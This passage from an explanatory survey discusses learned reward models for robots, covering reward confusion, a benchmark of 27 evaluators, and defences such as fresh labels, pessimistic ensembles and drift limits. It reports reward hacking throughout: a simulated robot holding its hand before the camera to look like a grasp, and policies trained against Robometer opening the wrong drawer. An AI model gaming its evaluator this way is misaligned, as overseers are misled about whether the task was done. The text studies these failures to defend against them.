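The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so too little training was not the cause. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so moving it toward the back of the head predicted the right preference about as well as moving it closer to the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, high joint speeds happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, and the robot folded its arm and spun. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward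 confusion.

Missing inputs caused even worse failures. In a separate feeding test, the learned reward led to 97 per cent success when the network received all the relevant information and 4 per cent when it could not detect the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the same limited information, so the learned reward was at fault. Irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, also reduced performance. On the scratching task, Tien and colleagues got much better results by adding a hand-designed input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

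Accuracy on new comparisons did not reliably predict these failures. When the researchers added noise to the answers, a network with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5 per cent. Collecting comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, could correct some of the errors, because a person would eventually see the spoon go behind the head and reject the clip. Tien and colleagues tested that remedy only briefly, and it would not help a network whose inputs don't include what the person objects to.

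### Noticing that no candidate reward fits

A robot can sometimes detect that its features are inadequate. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an arm that carries a cup across a table while a person keeps pushing it down to bring the cup closer to the surface. None of the robot's candidate rewards includes the distance to the table. An ordinary method would still pick one of them and might learn something unrelated to the table.

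Their method also estimates β, the number that measures how closely the person's actions follow the candidate rewards. Suppose pushing scores 2 lower than leaving the arm alone under every candidate. If β is 1, the chance of a push is 12 per cent, and if β is 0.1, it is 45 per cent. One push therefore multiplies the odds of the lower value over the higher one by almost four, and three pushes multiply them by more than 50. With a low β, the robot treats the pushes as weak evidence about the reward and changes its behaviour less. If a candidate explains the pushes, β stays high and the robot learns from them as usual.

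Bobu and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations and physical corrections on a robot arm with seven joints, using rewards with only a few features. They expect it to be less reliable with richer sets of candidate rewards, because at least one candidate will usually fit a single correction fairly well. The robot then mistakes a missing feature for a slightly careless push, and needs many more corrections before it can tell that no candidate fits them all. Even then, a low β doesn't identify the missing feature, so a person still has to work out that the robot should measure the cup's height above the table.

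## Do learned rewards survive being optimised?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that researchers trained to grasp objects using human comparisons. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

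The reward model had probably learned the raters' judgements correctly, and the raters were wrong because they had only one view. In other cases people judge correctly, but the model gives the wrong scores to behaviour that was rare in its training data. Either way, a reward model can match people's judgements of recorded runs and still lead to a bad policy, because training searches for whatever the model scores highest.

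### Why a small average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap between the trained policy's true return and the best possible return.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 recorded runs of a robot opening a drawer. On 999 of them, its score is off by 0.01. In the other run, the robot's arm blocks the camera, and the model gives 0.95 when the correct score is 0.05. The average error is 0.011. But if real successes score 0.90, the policy with the highest expected score blocks the camera every time, and the model's error on that policy's runs is 0.9.

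*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift, where good predictions on the training data don't guarantee good behaviour on the data that the optimised policy creates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives an upper limit on the regret from two quantities. One is the model's remaining error on the labelled data, which shrinks as people add labels. The other depends on how well those data cover the policies between the one trained on the learned reward and the one that the true reward would produce, and it can be arbitrarily large. In the drawer example, the final policy blocks the camera 1,000 times as often as the robot in the recordings did, and another 1,000 recordings of the same kind would add only about one more example of a blocked camera.

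### A test on 1,117 real videos

Liang and colleagues built a test, RRM-Bench-1K, for their survey of robotic reward models. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that such policies really produce. Annotators marked the moments when a robot completed or undid part of its task, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that rises and falls with the robot's progress. The annotators also noted whether each camera view showed enough to judge that progress.

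The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that chooses among fixed answers. The best of them judged finished runs well. In the 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete run the highest final score in 85 per cent of tasks, and the specialised model Flora-Rewarder did so in 75 per cent. A random choice would pick the most complete run in 44 per cent.

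Scores during a run were much less reliable. At one frame per second, the reference score changed 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes were decreases.

| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real | Fully completed runs in its top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% | 87% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 47% | 17% | 90% |
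| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% | 100% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 4% | 21% | 93% |
| A control that reads only the clock | 1.00 | 0% | none reported | 47% (chance) |

The correlation in the second column is a standard measure of how well a reward model tracks progress. Researchers compute it on successful runs, where later frames should score higher. The control achieves a perfect correlation without using the video, so a high correlation is little evidence that a model would lower its score after a mistake. RoboReward has only five grades, and its score stayed the same at 73 per cent of the changes, but it identified completed runs very well.

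In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf, and the reference score drops to zero. Of the nine evaluators' scores plotted for this run, five dropped to 0.05 or below, but two ended higher than before the accident.

A misplaced object is harder to detect than a dropped one, because the movement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. The general models detected at most 35 per cent of the falls that followed a wrong placement, hardly more than their usual rate of reporting falls. Several specialised models did better, but none detected more than half. There were only 54 such falls, so these percentages are rough.

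Some models also gave high final scores to failures. In 34 failed runs, the robot either moved plausibly without producing the required effect or broke a condition in the instruction. VLAC-8B scored 72 per cent of these runs at least as high as a typical completed run of the same task. Robometer did so for 9 per cent and Flora-Rewarder for 3 per cent.

None of the evaluators could mark a view as insufficient. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing of the task. When the researchers gave the general models two frames at a time from these videos, six of the seven still rated 55 to 99 per cent of the changes as progress. This part of the test was harsh because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. When given the whole video, the same models kept their scores nearly constant, which is about the best they could do without an option to abstain. Extra cameras helped the models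 that have a separate input for each camera, but using a bigger model helped very little.

### Behaviour that people rejected

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with people's judgements of real robots. They used videos in which several policies attempted the same task and a person scored each attempt, then checked how often the models ranked two attempts in the same order as the person. Guessing would match the person's order half the time. The models agreed with the person 72 to 77 per cent of the time on picking and placing, a little over 60 per cent on pouring, and only 52 to 62 per cent on using tools.

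When the models were wrong, they usually scored the robot too high. In a video from the researchers' own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another video, two of the models kept raising their scores while the robot spilled nuts beside the plate.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures, which are expensive to produce and which many research groups filter out of their data. They tested this by adding examples of failure to one model's prompt. Written descriptions made almost no difference, but videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10 per cent, but only after the researchers also showed it how the reward should change from moment to moment.

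One objection is that the models lack information about force and touch. The researchers reply that people judged the same behaviour correctly without that information. This is a good answer for a lid that hits a bowl, but it is weaker for a care robot, because BIRD's human raters often couldn't tell from video whether the tool was touching the patient.

### Training a robot against a reward model

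Tian and colleagues did not train a robot on the rewards they tested. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL team) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The reward was either Robometer's scores or, for comparison, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The team then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

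| Training reward | Simulation: opened the right drawer | Simulation: opened only the wrong one | Real arm: right drawer | Real arm: only the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

Robometer could barely distinguish a success from a run with the wrong drawer, but neither the success rate nor the usual accuracy check would have revealed this. It scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer run only 54 per cent of the time. The overall figure was high because the robot achieved very little in most failures, and the model scored those low. Training on RoboReward had the same effect as training on Robometer, raising success by 6 percentage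 points and wrong-drawer failures by 12.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula. Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty changes how often each outcome occurs like this:

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

A large β means a strong penalty and little change. On average, successes scored 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. If every run had the average score of its kind, a β of 0.5 would raise successes from 17 to about 30 per cent of runs and wrong-drawer runs from 14 to about 23 per cent, while other failures would fall from 69 to about 47 per cent. These shares are close to what training produced. With a β of 0.1, they would be 61, 37 and 2 per cent. Wrong-drawer runs become more common, even though they score slightly below successes, because both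 replace attempts that score far lower.

Strong optimisation also reduces success if the wrong behaviour gets the highest scores. Among 20,992 runs from a second starting policy and the policies trained from it, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest. In a related experiment, the policy could only learn which of 24 fixed noise patterns to use in generating its movements. In one training run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

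Researchers had already seen this second pattern in language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces curves from an earlier study, which show that the score from the reward model used in training diverges from the score a separate reference model gives the same answers.

### Predicting the failure

Based on the formula, an engineer can check the reward model before training by running the starting policy, having somebody label the outcomes, and scoring every run with the reward model. If the wrong-object runs have a higher average score than the runs they could replace, training will probably make wrong-object runs more common. In these experiments, the check needed between 120 and 512 runs, while training a policy once took 5,040.

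In a second task, Luo and colleagues used Robometer to train the arm to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position. The researchers therefore expected trouble in only one of three arrangements, the one with the decoy in the second position. In that arrangement, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose to 88 and 84 per cent. One of those two was the bad arrangement with the cubes swapped. Success with a learned reward in one layout may therefore be weak evidence that training will succeed in another.

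The check was right in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. But it requires somebody to name the failure in advance. It would also have missed the hand in front of the camera if the starting policy never put its hand there, because there would have been no such runs to score.

The last row of the drawer table shows a repair. After each simulated run, the computer puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and gives the new images to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. On the stacking task, this raised success from 19 to 82 per cent and eliminated wrong stacks. The repair needs a simulator for training. It also means that if the robot knocks over a cup that the instruction doesn't mention, the reward model can't penalise the accident, because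 the new images show the cup upright.

### Fresh data, pessimism and limits on drift

The most direct defence is to keep labelling what the robot currently does. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons throughout training, about half as often each time the length of training doubled. This gave them a usable reward early on and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later. The long Pong rallies described earlier came from a reward model trained only on early comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the current policy's runs with those of a reference policy. They prove a bound on their method's total regret that, under their assumptions, matches the bounds for earlier methods up to a constant factor.

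*CriticHack* provides some evidence for this defence on a robot task. It trained a small classifier to recognise success from 384 labelled runs. Three quarters of these came from policies trained during development, including some already optimised against a learned reward. Using the classifier as the reward raised success by 16 percentage points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Using Robometer from the same starting policy raised success by 8 points and wrong-drawer failures by 4. However, the classifier works for only one task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general reward model.

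New labels also can't correct a mistake that raters keep making. The system that learned to place the hand in front of the camera was designed to ask for new comparisons throughout training, but the raters couldn't see the problem without depth cues.

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust a run when they disagree. Suppose three models score a run 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.63, which may still be enough for training to favour the run. A pessimistic rule would use the lowest score, 0.2. The risk-averse planner in Lavaland worked similarly. Christiano and colleagues averaged their models' scores, so their method was not pessimistic.

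Taking a pessimistic score from several reward models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-drawer runs about as high as successes, so taking the lower of their two scores would probably not have prevented the failure. Tian and colleagues argue against relying on uncertainty estimates for a related reason. If a model was trained only on good behaviour, it is very hard to work out how often it will score bad behaviour highly. Researchers have reported benefits from ensembles in language models, but there is much less evidence for robots.

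A limit on drift keeps the new policy close to one that engineers already trust. This helps against strange behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. In the blocked-camera example, a policy that may not do anything more than ten times as often as before can block the camera in at most 1 per cent of runs. The limit helps less with a fault that is already common. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every point they measured, so gentler training only slowed the problem. It would also have slowed the improvement in success.

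### Selecting runs instead of paying for them

An engineer can also use a reward model without training a policy to maximise it, for example to choose the best of several recorded runs or to discard poor training data. The model then has to rank finished runs roughly correctly, which the best evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K did well. RoboReward missed 96 per cent of the falls in that test, but 93 per cent of the runs it ranked in the top tenth were complete. Selection also can't create new ways of exploiting the model, because it only chooses among existing runs.

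Choosing the best of many candidates can still exploit a learned model's errors. Suppose one run in 100 exploits a flaw and outscores every run that doesn't. The top-scoring run will be one of these about 4 per cent of the time in a pool of 4, and about 63 per cent of the time in a pool of 100. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) compared pools of 8 and 32 candidates in two simulated tasks, with a learned evaluator picking the best from each pool. On a walking task, the gap between the chosen candidate and the best available one grew from 0.047 to 0.083 with the larger pool. On a running task, the gap was tiny with 8 candidates and smaller still with 32. A larger pool therefore doesn't always widen the gap, but it gives the evaluator's errors more chances to affect the choice.

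Training applies far more pressure than selection because each round starts from behaviour that the model has already scored highly. The *CriticHack* policies went through 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and a policy in simulation may go through millions of steps. Rewarding every step also requires the model to lower its score as soon as something goes wrong. Rewarding only the final score does not remove the danger. In the drawer task, it increased wrong-drawer failures by 11 percentage points, as did Robometer's published recipe, which rewards progress at each step and ends the run once the model detects success.

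Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be more accurate the harder a policy is optimised against it. The results so far fit this. Current models are accurate enough to sort finished runs, and people can check the few runs the models select. None of the 27 evaluators is accurate enough to be the only reward in long training, where the policy has thousands of attempts to find the cases the model gets wrong.
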